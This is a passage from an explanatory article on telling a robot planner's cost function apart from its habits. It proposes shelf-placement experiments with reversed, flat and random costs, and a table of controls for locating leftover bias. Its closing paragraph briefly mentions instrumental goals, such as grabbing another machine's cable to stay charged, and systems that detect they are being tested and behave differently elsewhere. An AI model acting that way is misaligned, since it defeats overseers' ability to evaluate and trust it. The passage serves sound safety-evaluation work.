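- Moving right earns 1, any other move earns 0, and the gripper picks the highest reward.
- Moving right earns −1, any other move earns 0, and the gripper picks the lowest reward.
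- No move earns anything, and the gripper moves right whatever the reward.

More observation doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same moves everywhere. Choosing the simplest explanation probably doesn't identify the true one either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The three explanations above require little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so their programs are close to the shortest possible length. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases is probably longer, and reversing both the wishes and the planner gives an account of about the same length as the realistic one. This part of the argument is less strict than the first, because program length depends on the programming language.

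An observer therefore has to add assumptions, for example that people usually choose what they want. With a separate planner, engineers face only one of the two unknowns, because they can read in the robot's code that the planner picks the option with the lowest cost. In a policy trained on demonstrations, any planning happens inside the network, so both unknowns remain.

### Changing the cost and nothing else

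An experimenter can learn more by changing the cost function than by only watching the robot. The first explanation predicts that behaviour will follow the new reward, while the third predicts the same moves under every reward. The second reverses both signs, so it makes the same predictions as the first, but an experimenter who knows the planner's code can rule it out.

None of the robot studies described so far has run this experiment in full. It could use a robot arm that puts boxes on shelf A or shelf B. The encoder, world model, search settings and starting positions stay the same, and only the cost changes:

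- Original: the goal picture shows the box on shelf A.
- Reversed: the goal picture shows the box on shelf B.
- Flat: every outcome costs 0.
- Random: each run gets a new target, drawn with equal chances from places all over the table, so the costs favour no place on average.

Negating the embedding distance would be a poor way to reverse the cost, because the planner would then search for the scene least like the goal image, which might be one where the camera is covered.

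Let $q_A$ be the share of boxes that end up on shelf A when the cost favours A, and $q_B$ the share that end up there when it favours B. Then

$$\text{effect of the cost}=q_A-q_B,\qquad\text{leftover bias}=\frac{q_A+q_B}{2}-\frac12$$

If only the cost directs a competent robot, the effect is 100 percentage points and the bias is 0. The shelf robot with an 80% habit and a weight of 1 on its cost would put 92% of the boxes on A in the first condition and 60% in the second, which gives an effect of 32 points and a bias of 26 points towards A. The flat condition, which is the zero-cost check from the first section, would expose this habit. In V-JEPA 2-AC, steady drift under a flat cost would be surprising.

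A leftover bias has several possible sources, and each control changes one of them.

| Control | Result | Likely source of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the positions of the two shelves | the bias stays on the same side of the table | planner, arm or camera |
| Change the planner's random numbers and the order in which it lists plans | the bias changes | planner |
| Compare measured box positions instead of embeddings | the bias disappears | embedding distance |
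| Repeat the task in simulation, with the exact simulator as world model | the bias disappears | learned world model |
| Retrain on recordings with the shares of A and B exchanged | the bias moves to shelf B | demonstrations |
| Retrain several times on balanced recordings | a bias remains, perhaps towards different shelves | possibly training itself |

The experimenter should also remove any critic or policy, or test it separately, because a critic trained for an old target can still steer the robot towards that target. LeWAM would be a good system to start with, since it can act with its policy alone or with its planner. If a policy takes instructions instead of a cost, the experimenter can swap, omit or randomise the instruction.

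The last row of the table needs another test, because a bias can survive retraining without being a goal. A frozen world model can affect a planning robot's actions only through its predictions, so any goal the model had would have to appear as prediction errors that favour one outcome. The halved movements on Wall were ordinary errors with the same cause in every scene. An experimenter could block the usual route to shelf A or move the shelf across the room. If the errors then changed in a way that still brought boxes to the shelf, that would be evidence of an emergent goal.

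Detecting a small bias takes many runs. A share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 2.5 with 400. At 16 seconds per action and 18 actions per run, as in V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place tests, 400 runs would take about 32 hours per condition.

A flat cost also removes instrumental goals, such as taking another machine's cable to keep the battery charged, so testing with a flat cost would not reveal them. An experimenter has to look for them using the cost the robot will actually have, in situations where taking the cable would lower that cost. Even then, Dalrymple and colleagues warn, tests can miss a system that detects that it is being tested and behaves differently elsewhere.
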